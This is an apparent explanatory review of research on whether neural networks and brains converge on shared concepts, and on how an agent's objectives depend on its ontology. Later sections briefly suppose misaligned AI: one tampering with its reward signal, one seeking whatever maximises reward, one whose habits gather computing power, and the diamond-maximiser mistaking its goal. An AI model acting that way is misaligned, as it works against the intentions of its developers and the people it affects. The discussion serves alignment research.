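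Agreement is weaker for broader categories. Atran, Medin and Ross (2002), in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, asked Maya, Menominee and other American groups to sort local species into piles. Their groupings had an average correlation of 0.75 with scientific ones at the level of "oak" or "dog", but only about 0.5 when broader groups were included. The Itza' Maya put bats with birds, and venomous coral snakes with vipers. They also classify many plants they never use, so usefulness alone doesn't explain their categories.

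Other broad concepts also vary. Anindilyakwa has no word for "bird", and the closest word also covers bats and most kinds of insects. *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication* describes broad categories that have a common name in English but not in Chinese, and others that have one in Chinese but not in English. Yet people connect concepts in similar ways. UPF's *Why do both birds and planes have wings* (2026) reports common patterns in how nearly 2,000 languages reuse a word, or part of one, for different things.

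All these comparisons are between humans, who have similar brains, bodies and needs. They could agree about dogs because dogs are an obvious category in the world, or because evolution built the same categories into everyone. Agreement among people is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of minds.

### Brains compared with networks

Artificial networks have no human ancestry, so similarities between them and the brain are more informative. Most of the recent comparisons use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks neural activity through changes in blood flow. Some score similarity by fitting a formula that predicts brain responses from a network's internal activity, then testing it on new images. Another method, representational similarity analysis, measures how different the responses to each pair of images are in the brain and in the network, then correlates the two sets of differences.

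Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used recordings from eight people who had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. They compressed each person's responses separately, using only photographs that nobody else in the group had seen. They then looked for a rotation that would align one person's responses with another's, again without any shared photographs. To test the alignment, they took one person's response to a photograph and ranked another person's responses to 515 photographs by how closely they matched it. They also tested four networks on those photographs, but fitted the translation between network and brain responses using known pairs.

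| What they matched with a person's brain responses | Average rank of the right photograph | Right photograph came first |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's brain | 2.11 | 82% |
| Best network, with a flexible linear translation | 5.86 | 51% |
| Best network, with a translation that preserves distances | 13.33 | 29% |
| Chance | 258 | 0.2% |

The networks did far better than chance, but other people's brains did better still, even without paired examples. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that using the same compression method for every brain may have contributed to the match between people.

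Two scans of the same person looking at the same photograph differ, so no model can predict a scan perfectly. It is fairer to judge a model on the explainable signal, the part of the response that repeats. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues don't estimate what share of this signal the networks predicted, but they give a rough human benchmark. Predictions of a person's responses correlated with the real responses at 0.43 on average when based on that person's own data, and at 0.35 when based on someone else's. Predictions from other people's data therefore reached 81% of the correlation, or about two thirds of the predicted variance.

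Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Uncovering Brain-Like Hierarchical Patterns in Vision-Language Models through fMRI-Based Neural Encoding* (2025) reports that patterns from models of images and text account for a median of 60–70% of the variance in fMRI signals. That figure measures how well a weighted mixture of the patterns reproduces the signal, a different task from identifying one photograph among 515. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025) used electrical recordings from the scalps of ten people and scored models by the correlation between predicted and recorded signals. It compared a combined vision and language model with each model alone to isolate what the other contributed.

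*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) made the broadest comparison, covering more than 600 vision and language models. It found that similarity to the brain rises before performance does during training, and suggests that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards greater ability. This order fits the suggestion but doesn't establish it, since a network could acquire brain-like representations and greater ability from the same data without one depending on the other.

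The data are also the main reason for caution, because people took the photographs, chose what to photograph and wrote the text. Labels don't seem to be essential, though. DINOv2, the network with the average rank of 5.86, learned from images without labels and did better than CLIP, which learned from images with captions. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) also reports a match with the visual cortex for a network that learned by predicting what the eyes would see next.

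For language, human data may matter more. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared language models with brain scans of six adults reading 243 sentences and found that the match was specific to human language. An AI trained mainly on other data might match the brain less well.

Even training on human language doesn't fully reproduce human concepts. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that, in their early and middle layers, language models arrange colours much as people perceive them, but the resemblance fades towards the output. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models which also process images name typical reds and greens as people do, but often name less typical shades differently, and use 21 common colour words instead of eleven.

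## Evidence from comparing trained networks

Researchers can compare two artificial networks much more closely than a network and a brain, because they can record every number inside both networks, test them on millions of inputs, and connect part of one to part of the other. These comparisons show networks that process the same kind of data often organise it in similar ways. When two networks process different kinds of data, such as photographs and text, their broad categories are similar, but the details match much less.

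### Ways to compare two networks

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, which is its representation of that input. Engineers call the list an embedding when it sums up a whole text or image. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains that independent training produces incompatible coordinate systems, so comparing two networks' lists number by number is useless.

Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids this problem by comparing which inputs each network places close together. For each input i, researchers list the k inputs with the most similar representations in network A, and do the same for network B. The score for that input is the share of the list that the networks have in common,

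|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

and the overall score is the average over all inputs.

For example, suppose a vision network processes photographs of a sleeping beagle, a running poodle, a parked taxi and a moving bus, a language model processes their captions, and we compare only the single nearest neighbour of each input (k = 1). In the vision network, the two dogs are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the two vehicles. The language model gives the same results except that the bus's nearest neighbour is the poodle, because both captions describe movement. The nearest neighbours match for three of the four inputs, so the score is 0.75. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.33 on average, since each input has three possible neighbours.

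Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two networks arrange a whole set of inputs. Researchers measure the similarity of every pair of inputs in each network, which gives two tables, and CKA measures how closely the tables match. A score of 1 means the tables are identical apart from an overall scale.

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small adapter layer, and train only the adapter. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main results. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together two vision networks trained on different collections of photographs, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Merullo and colleagues later connected a vision network to a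 language model with a single linear map, and the combination could caption images and answer questions about them. Because the adapter does some of the translating, these experiments show that a simple translation exists at a particular layer, not that the two representations are the same.

Wentworth and Lorell also count model merging, in which engineers combine the weights of several networks into one, as evidence of convergence. It is weaker evidence than stitching, because engineers usually merge fine-tuned versions of a single original network. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* recounts an experiment that shows how much this shared origin matters. Copies of a network finished their training separately, and researchers could blend the copies' weights without losing much accuracy only if the copies had first trained as one network. That shared training had to last for 3% of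 the total for one image classifier and 20% for a larger one.

Other researchers look for individual features that two networks share. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each representation as a weighted sum of a few of them. One feature might be active whenever a text is about dogs. To match features across networks, researchers run both networks on the same inputs and pair the features that are active on the same inputs. A feature can score well on automatic tests of interpretability without reflecting anything the network learned, so a fair comparison needs a baseline from networks with random weights.

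Some matches can be found without an autoencoder. Huh and colleagues describe "Rosetta Neurons", single units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision networks. For language models, *The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment* (2026) cites Bürger and colleagues, who found a two-dimensional representation of truth in models of various sizes and families. These results show that some features recur, but not what share of a network's features do. Matches are also easier to notice than features with no counterpart, and the best-known ones are simple. Edge detectors are an efficient way to encode almost any photograph, so finding them in every vision network is little evidence that the networks share a concept of dogs.

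### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and captions are the shadows, and the networks learn an increasingly good model of the world that cast them.

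Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks by nearest-neighbour overlap. Networks that performed well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than weak networks did. They then compared vision networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision networks' arrangement of the pictures.

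The highest scores were only about 0.16. Identical arrangements would score 1 and chance is about 0.01, so the networks do share something. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a single task. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, training favours simple solutions, which leaves less room for networks to differ. This third cause resembles Wentworth's guess that training favours solutions that survive small changes, although simplicity and robustness are different properties.

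Huh and colleagues also proved a result about an idealised world. The world consists of a series of events, and each kind of observation, such as a photograph or a caption, captures an event completely. A network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. If it learns this perfectly, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

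log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))].

Suppose a dog appears in 10% of moments, a dog lead appears in 10%, and both appear in 5%. Their pointwise mutual information is log₂(0.05 / (0.1 × 0.1)) ≈ 2.3 bits. If one network learns from photographs and another from captions, the events have the same statistics for both, so both networks end up with the same table of similarities.

In this idealised world, each event is an exact natural latent over its photograph and its caption. Either one reveals the whole event, and once the event is known, neither adds any information about the other. Real photographs and captions are far from meeting these conditions. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and no picture clearly conveys a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they found that the scores rose when they used more detailed captions, as expected if missing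 information is part of the problem.

### Translating embeddings without paired examples

A similarity score suggests that a translation between two networks might exist. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built one for text. Their system, vec2vec, starts with embeddings of a million passages from one model and embeddings of a different million passages from another. It never receives two embeddings of the same passage. It learns to convert embeddings from either model into a shared space and out again, under four requirements:

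- Translated embeddings must be hard to tell apart from real ones. A separate network learns to spot the difference, and the translator learns to fool it.
- An embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its own model must come back almost unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back must also return to where it started.
- Similarities between passages must survive translation.

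To test the system, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's embedding from one model to another and checked whether the closest embedding in the second model belonged to the same passage. The results below are for pairs of models built on different base networks. Without translation, the closest embedding in these pairs almost never belonged to the same passage.

| What they translated | Number of candidates | Right one came first |
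|---|---|---|
| Passages like those in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Passages, to or from CLIP, which also learned from images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first row is the best evidence so far that separately trained networks organise the same material in the same way. The theorems about natural latents and condensation guarantee that a translation exists, but they set no practical limit on how hard it is to compute. In this case, a fairly small network learns the translation from the shapes of the two spaces.

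The lower rows show that the translator, which learned from questions and encyclopaedia passages, was almost useless on medical records for some pairs of models. Jha and colleagues also tested whether a patient's conditions could be read from a record's translated embedding. For models with different base networks, at least one of ten guesses was right for only 9–36% of records, compared with 76–100% when they used the original embeddings. So the translation preserves enough to recognise many texts but loses much of the information about patients' conditions.

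The method is fragile too. Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. For one pair of models, removing either the requirement about similarities or the one about translating there and back reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero. This fragility may reflect the training method more than the embeddings. The choice of models matters more for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Engineers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together, and this shared objective pushes the models toward similar geometry. Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same objective and kind of data.

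### Correcting for the size of the networks

Two unrelated networks can look similar just because they are large. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons for this.

The first is width, which is how many numbers each representation contains. In the comparisons between vision and language, the width ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. When the width is much larger than the number of inputs, even random representations place nearly every pair of inputs at right angles. Two random networks then have nearly the same table of similarities, and CKA gives them a high score.

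The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while networks with 40 and 80 layers have 3,200. Larger networks are usually wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if they shared nothing.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures. They repeated the whole comparison on many shuffled sets, including the search for the best layers, and found the score τ that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The corrected score is

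(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where s is the original score, and it is zero if s is below τ. If the original score is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a pair's CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The networks matched on which inputs were near each other, but not on the distances between those inputs. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are neighbours.

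Width also affects how to interpret *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), which compared 16 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA score between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models take in questions in similar ways but reason about them differently.

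The high score before the decision is weak evidence of agreement. In a separate comparison, models with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, while trained models scored only 0.612. Usama and Chang used uncorrected scores on a few hundred questions at a time, and the models' representations have thousands of dimensions, which probably accounts for much of the apparent agreement. The number of dimensions is less likely to explain the drop after the decision, because it is the same in every layer of a model. But the last layers of a language model prepare its next word, and these models have different vocabularies, so their representations could differ in those layers even if the models share many concepts.

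Usama and Chang also tested whether shared information affects what models do. A classifier trained to predict when one model would answer correctly was right about another model 66% of the time. This is only slight evidence of sharing, since always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Deleting the information that the classifier relied on changed only 1.5–5.5% of the answers. This raises a difficulty for the argument about objectives, because it suggests that a network can contain a concept that has almost no effect on what the network does.

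### Larger and less tidy data

Agreement was easy with the four photographs of dogs and vehicles because each dog had only one other dog to be near. Suppose the collection also includes a running beagle, a sleeping poodle, a moving taxi and a parked bus. The vision network may now place the sleeping beagle nearest to the sleeping poodle, which looks similar, while the language model places it nearest to the other beagle. If the two networks' nearest neighbours differ in this way for every photograph, the score falls to zero, even though neither network has changed.

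In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that real networks behave much like this. At k = 10, the overlap between a vision network and a language model was 0.135 with 1,024 captioned pictures to choose from and 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of networks that processed the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more, so not every pair's score falls close to zero as the collection grows.

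Agreement remained stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was kept at 1% of the collection's size. The original test used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, which is also about 1%, so it measured agreement about rough groups. Koepke and colleagues argue that the same is true of the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) raises a different problem with the apparent contrast between local and global agreement after that correction. The local and global measures also differed in whether they depended on exact distances, so the comparison changed two things at once.

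The reported trend with ability is also weaker than it first appeared. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, in the original setting. Newer models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge were no longer more similar to the vision networks. The trend partly continued on two measures tied more closely to predicting text.

Real data also don't pair each picture with exactly one caption. Koepke and colleagues used a collection with 11 captions for each picture and another with 12 pictures for each caption, and the usual overlap scores fell as they added more captions or pictures. Some of this fall comes from the measure, because if a picture has 11 captions, a caption's nearest neighbours are likely to be other captions of the same picture, while the picture's nearest neighbour has to be a different picture. Koepke and colleagues treat this result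 as a fault in the test and draw no conclusion from it about the networks.

Their most informative experiment measured how much of the gap comes from captions that leave things out. They generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted by object class. Longer captions raised agreement up to about 100–250 words and then made little difference. Measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between inputs, agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% as high as agreement between two vision networks. Measured by representational similarity analysis, which compares the full ordering of similarities, it was only 51–58% as high. Vision networks agreed closely with each other about fine detail, and so did language models, so the two kinds of network seem to organise detail in different but equally consistent ways.

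This is strong evidence against full convergence between networks that process different kinds of data, but weaker evidence against shared concepts. Two people can both understand "beagle" and "asleep" and still disagree about whether a sleeping beagle is more like a sleeping poodle or a running beagle. Measured by nearest-neighbour overlap, that would count as no agreement. An objective such as keeping beagles asleep needs both concepts, but doesn't depend on which matters more to overall similarity.

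Researchers still disagree about what the networks have in common. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) sums up the evidence as showing that convergence is real but more often local than global. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what "Platonic object" the representations converge to.

### Shared data and human-scale inputs

Networks might agree because they learned from much the same data. Most large vision and language models learn from the internet, and Usama and Chang cite Li and colleagues (2025), who identify overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similarity. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that today's large models cannot have completely independent training data.

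The same work argues that shared data are not the only reason for the similarities it found. Vision models learn from pixels and language models from words, so they have little training data directly in common. Networks trained on very different collections of images, such as ImageNet and captioned pictures from across the web, also share structure. These arguments weaken the simplest version of the objection, that networks agree because they were trained on the same data.

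A broader objection remains, and it also limits the comparisons with brains. People chose what to photograph, wrote the captions, and designed the cameras for human eyes. Adding satellite images and medical scans would widen the range, but people also built the satellites and scanners and chose where to point them. Networks could therefore agree about the human view of the world while minds that learned from other sources formed different concepts. The theory of natural latents allows for this, because a natural latent always depends on which observables an agent compares.

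Experiments that vary the type of input give mixed results. Huh and colleagues compared how colours occur together in photographs with how language models represent colour words, and both roughly matched the arrangement of colours that people perceive. Gröger and colleagues found that language models shared neighbours with large video networks, but less so with small ones. Koepke and colleagues repeated their tests with video and sound, and overlap again fell as the collections grew. More capable language models were slightly closer to the video network but no closer to the audio network, perhaps because the sound captions were short. Koepke and colleagues also cite a study by Hadgi and colleagues that found weaker agreement for networks trained only on three-dimensional shapes, unless researchers carefully selected which part of the representation to compare.

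None of these experiments shows whether networks agree because they learn from the same world or because people made similar choices about their training data. Agreement falls when the sensors change, but both explanations predict this, because different sensors pick up different information. A better test would train networks on recordings of the same places through very different sensors, such as radar and microphones, with no human captions and as little human selection as possible. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* calls separating shared data from shared world structure an open question.

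For the argument about objectives, the answer matters less for some AI systems than for others. An AI that learns mostly from human text and images may acquire many of our concepts simply because its data are full of them, even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false for minds in general. There would be much less reason to expect our concepts in a system that learned mainly from its own experiments, or from instruments that detect things people can't perceive. Robots are an intermediate case, and Huh and colleagues report that robotics does not yet have a standard way of representing the state of the world. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes that hypothesis as largely unexplored for models that predict the results of actions, which are the models most relevant to an agent's choices.

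### Whether the comparisons measure natural latents

The survey entry *Natural Abstractions* lists Huh and colleagues' paper among the outputs of research on natural abstractions, and Wentworth and Lorell cite it as a sign that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. But similar geometry does not establish mediation or redundancy, the two conditions that define a natural latent.

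Two networks can have identical representations without containing a natural latent. For example, both might record all of the artist's first picture. That record mediates between the two pictures but isn't redundant, yet every similarity score between the networks would be perfect.

Networks can also contain the same natural latent and score badly when compared, because a natural latent remains natural after any reversible relabelling. One network could store the temperature of a gas as an ordinary number, and another as a scrambled code. Both would contain the full latent, but inputs with similar temperatures would be neighbours only in the first network. Identifiability theory can rule out such scrambling for some networks with identical predictions, but the definition of a natural latent doesn't.

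A direct test would start by choosing the observables. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of small patches from a picture of a bicycle, where the bicycle's colour is redundant because any patch reveals it. Researchers would look for a variable inside a network that tracks the colour. To test redundancy, they would measure how well each patch alone predicts that variable. To test mediation, they would measure how much the patches still reveal about one another once the variable is known. The colour alone would probably fail the mediation test, because the patches also share information about the lighting and the design of the frame.

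Some findings come close to the redundancy half of such a test. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) reports that the redundancy in natural data extends to the tasks as well as the inputs. If different parts of an input can each provide the answer to a task, that answer is roughly a redundant variable. The broad categories that vision and language models share might be redundant over photographs and captions in the same way. But a category such as "dog" is unlikely to mediate between a photograph and a detailed caption, because the two have much more in common than the category.

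No published experiment seems to have found a variable inside a trained network and shown that it meets both conditions. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to use the theory to build an image editor on top of a standard image-generating network. They hoped to edit natural latents inside the network, so that each edit would change something people recognise, such as the position of one person's head. The editor did not work very well. They had deliberately tried the easiest approach at every step, and they learned so little from the failure that they came to regard the project as a major mistake.

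Wentworth had earlier tried something similar on a small network that generates handwritten digits, and thought it worked quite well. He later said the two attempts had been about equally successful. The standard for the first was much lower, since he had only wanted to move something in the image in some natural way. These failures are weak evidence against natural latents in networks, because a hurried method could easily miss them, but they do mean that the theory has yet to prove useful for finding concepts in networks.

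Wentworth and Lorell also warn against applying the theory directly to language models, and think anyone who tries is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions, language and agency. Wentworth argues that text already consists of high-level symbols that people made. A pattern linking the words "human" and "dog" is a fact about writing, and working out what it implies about actual humans and dogs is hard. Pixels have a simpler relationship to physical objects, so he prefers to study networks that generate images.

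Some readers disagreed. One argued that internet text is so entangled with the structure of the world that lessons about how networks learn should carry over from text to images. That is a good reason to use language models to study how networks learn in general. The difficulty remains for natural latents over physical things, because their observables have to be parts of the physical world. Text can also provide observables, such as two halves of a document, but a latent over those would mainly describe the document. The successful translations between text models are therefore evidence about how networks organise what people have written, and only indirectly about the things people write about, such as dogs or gases.

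## Whether an agent can want something it has no concept of

Shared concepts limit an AI's objectives only if the AI has to build its objectives out of its concepts. The argument that it must applies to agents that plan:

1. An agent that plans predicts the outcome of each action it considers, scores the outcomes, and takes the action with the best score.
2. It predicts outcomes in terms of its own ontology. Each predicted outcome is a set of values for the latents in its world model.
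3. Its scores depend only on these predictions.
4. Two outcomes with the same description in its ontology therefore get the same score.
5. An agent that wants something gives a higher score to an outcome that contains it than to an otherwise identical outcome that lacks it.
6. So the agent can't want anything that makes no difference to how it describes outcomes.

If an agent describes outcome w as φ(w) and scores it as U(φ(w)), then any two outcomes with the same description get the same score. An agent that thinks about ten coins only through the number of heads gives all 252 arrangements with five heads the same description. It can want five heads, but it can't want the first coin in particular to be one of them.

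A "concept" here is anything the agent's ontology can express, including combinations, so an agent with the concepts of a horse and a horn can want a unicorn. In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) similarly concludes from an engineering perspective that a system that models its environment has to express its goals in the model's categories.

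### Liking football

Steven Byrnes's *My AGI threat model* (2021) applies the argument to a likely design for advanced AI. The design has a world model, a planner and a critic, which Byrnes calls a value function. Separate code calculates the reward that trains the critic.

The reward code can respond to anything its programmers choose, such as a button press or a pattern in a camera image, but the critic receives only the latents in the world model. Byrnes compares this with a person who likes football. The person has learned the concept of football, and people can like or dislike only things they have learned a concept for. A pattern of sensations they have no concept of might be very rewarding if they came across it, but they can't like it yet or plan to bring it about.

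An agent can also want something that its reward system cannot assess. For example, a person can like the idea that the universe is infinite, although the parts of the brain that detect pain or tasty food cannot assess that idea. In this design, reward shapes an objective only by changing the scores of concepts the agent already has, so an AI may want something quite different from what its developers rewarded.

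### Wanting the thing itself

An agent can want more than its own sensations or beliefs, even though it has no other access to the world. Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains that people's objectives depend on the true values of latents, which they may never learn. People want their friends to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing it. Someone can hope that a person who went missing ten years ago has had a good life, without ever finding out.

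Planning lets an agent care about the world itself, rather than only about its own beliefs. Suppose Alice can either help a friend or take a pill that will convince her the friend is happy. Her world model predicts that after the pill the friend will be miserable and Alice will be wrongly content. If she scores plans by the latent for the friend's happiness, taking the pill gets a low score. This requires only that her world model represent the friend's happiness separately from her own future belief about it.

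An AI that tried to learn what people want could easily confuse what they care about with what they see. In Wentworth's example, the AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI concludes that people object to genocide only when the news reports it.

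Alice can even value the happiness of people she will never think about. Wentworth compares a world model to a computer program that calculates each part of the world only when needed. To choose well, Alice only has to calculate how her actions change what she values.

People can also want ghosts to be happy, even if there are no ghosts, because having the concept is enough. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is to find which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latents that someone's values depend on, though sometimes nothing corresponds to them. The argument about planning can't show by itself that agents have similar objectives, because two agents might each want only what they have concepts of and still have no concepts in common.

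### New concepts bring new wants

A reader of *My AGI threat model* pointed out that a person who has played other sports can imagine football without having heard of it, and decide that it sounds fun. The reader wondered how many basic concepts an agent needs before it can build the others, or whether that number is well defined.

This objection doesn't refute the premises, because the person wants the game only after imagining it. But then we can conclude little about what an agent could come to want, because an agent with 1,000 concepts can form about 166 million combinations of three and about 2.6 × 10^23 combinations of ten. For an agent that thinks well, the practical limit is how many concepts it would have to combine to express an objective. That number matters mainly to theorists who want to assign probabilities to objectives.

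New wants often come from old ones. In an example from Byrnes, an agent that wants to invent a better microscope works out that a smaller laser would help, and so comes to want the laser. An agent's wants also influence which concepts it develops. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) points out that a large colour vocabulary may be more useful in a world full of bright synthetic dyes than it was before they existed. On this view, a concept's usefulness depends on the agent's goals, and those goals depend on its ontology, so the agent has to revise its goals and ontology together. An AI with unusual objectives might therefore develop unusual concepts and use them to form even stranger objectives.

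### Wanting by description

A woman in a restaurant orders whatever her friend is having and gets a dish she has never heard of. She wanted the same meal as her friend, and any other dish would have satisfied her equally well if her friend had chosen it. This fits the argument, because she described what she wanted using concepts she already had.

However, a description can refer to things far beyond the agent's other concepts, which weakens Byrnes's example of the nameless pattern. A person who has the concept of pleasure can want a pleasure they have never felt, and try unfamiliar foods until one provides it. An AI with a concept of its own reward could likewise search for whatever produces the most reward. It would want the pattern only as a means to reward, but would still bring it about.

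People often rely on descriptions when their concepts are poor. *The pointer resolution problem* describes an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. A modern listener may suspect that the altruist really cares about something closer to suffering and answer "yes" without explaining any theory of moral status. One reader doubted that the modern concepts are much less confused than the idea of a soul.

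Another reader proposed using a description to aim an AI at making the decisions that humans would collectively want it to make. Such an AI needs concepts of humans, decisions and wanting, which a language model can learn from human writing, but it doesn't need a finished theory of what humans want. The same reader warned that other text in the prompt can easily change which description a language model follows.

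### Ends that nothing represents

A simple thermostat has a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools until it closes a circuit and turns on the heating. The strip tracks the current temperature, but nothing in the device predicts a warmer room or compares it with a colder one. A male moth can find a distant female by flying upwind when it smells her scent and zigzagging when it loses the trail. These rules lead to offspring whether or not anything in the moth represents offspring.

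Planners behave like this too. In Byrnes's example, someone puts on their shoes because they picture themselves eating sweets from the shop ten minutes later. After many trips, the person may feel like putting on the shoes without picturing any sweets. The habit still helps them get sweets, but nothing in their mind has to represent the sweets at the time.

So behaviour can be reliably directed at an end without a concept of it, and the argument from planning doesn't cover such behaviour. But these systems lack flexibility. If someone leaves a window open, the thermostat just keeps the heating on, whereas a person who wants a warm room closes the window. Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests that this difference is general, since an agent that can achieve enough different goals must contain a predictive model. The theorem doesn't show that the agent represents any particular end it has.

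This is only partly reassuring about AI. A system with very many trained habits could do serious harm that it never represented, for instance if most of those habits happened to gather computing power. In a position paper on the difficulty of aligning advanced AI, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann are concerned with "internally-represented goals" that an AI carries into situations unlike those in its fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a general model. The argument from planning applies to those goals, but it can't rule out dangerous habits.

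### A critic with features of its own

The third premise is harder to defend for real neural networks, where the critic may not receive a list of separate concepts. A reader of *My AGI threat model* thought it more likely that the score would be another output of the world model's network, or a function of all the network's activity at once. Byrnes accepted this and said he had been thinking of more brain-like networks, which break a scene into parts. He still made the weaker claim that the same camera images could get different scores depending on whether the network interprets them as a woman differentiating both sides of an equation or as a woman writing funny symbols.

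A critic that reads all the activity could compute features that the world model never uses. If the activity consists of ten units, each on or off, and the critic can score the patterns in any way, there are as many possible objectives as there are for ten coins. Counting heads would then no longer reduce the number of possible objectives.

Something similar may happen in people. A listener can keep preferring songs with a certain chord change without having heard of chords. They can't set out to write a song with that chord change, but they can plan to hear more songs like their favourites, and they will keep choosing songs that have it.

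The critic can distinguish between predicted outcomes only if they produce different activity in the network and it can extract the difference. If the network stores the temperature of a room as a scrambled code, a critic of realistic size can't use it. But an agent that tracks every molecule in the room and has never worked out the temperature could still want the room to be warm, as long as its critic could average the molecules' energies.

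Given this objection, the agent still needs usable information about what it wants, but the variable its critic depends on may not be one of the concepts it predicts with. We would then learn less about two networks' objectives from evidence that they share the concepts they use for prediction. Training might still tend to produce critics that rely on those concepts, because they are already there and useful, but the argument from planning doesn't establish this.

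### When the ontology changes

An agent's objective may stop making sense when the agent learns a better ontology. De Blanc (2011) named this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Defining the objective only in terms of the agent's sensations avoids the problem, because the list of possible sensations doesn't change. But de Blanc found this unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with it.

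De Blanc's alternative is to keep the old objective and translate each new state into the old ontology. If U scores the old states and φ turns a new state into an old one, or into probabilities for several old ones, the new objective is U(φ(new state)). To find φ, his program searches for translations in both directions that make each model match the other as closely as possible.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the positions in between look alike. It then learns that there are five. The program matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position about equally between the old second and third. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

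The translation is less accurate for an objective about the interior of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same translation would give a full score to the fourth of the five positions and about half that to the middle one. The translation preserves objectives about the ends because the agent can recognise the ends under either model.

#### The diamond-maximiser

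The standard thought experiment is in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, part of an online reference on AI alignment that Yudkowsky started. Programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an AI to make as much diamond as possible, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the AI's world model, atoms have no parts, and the number 6 marks an atom as carbon. The AI's objective is to maximise the number of 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s, but it then finds evidence of nuclear physics.

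If the AI can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, its best explanation of the evidence is an enormous computer, built from such atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the AI sees. The AI then tries to make diamonds in the world that contains this computer, and the simulated diamonds it sees don't count toward its goal.

If the AI can accept nuclear physics, its new world model contains no indivisible carbon, so the AI needs something else to count. Nuclei with six protons are the obvious choice. But carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same kinds of bond, and the old objective doesn't specify whether to count it. According to Arbital, problems of this kind are likely to appear long before an AI discovers new physics, because it will find more efficient ways to represent diamonds as it learns.

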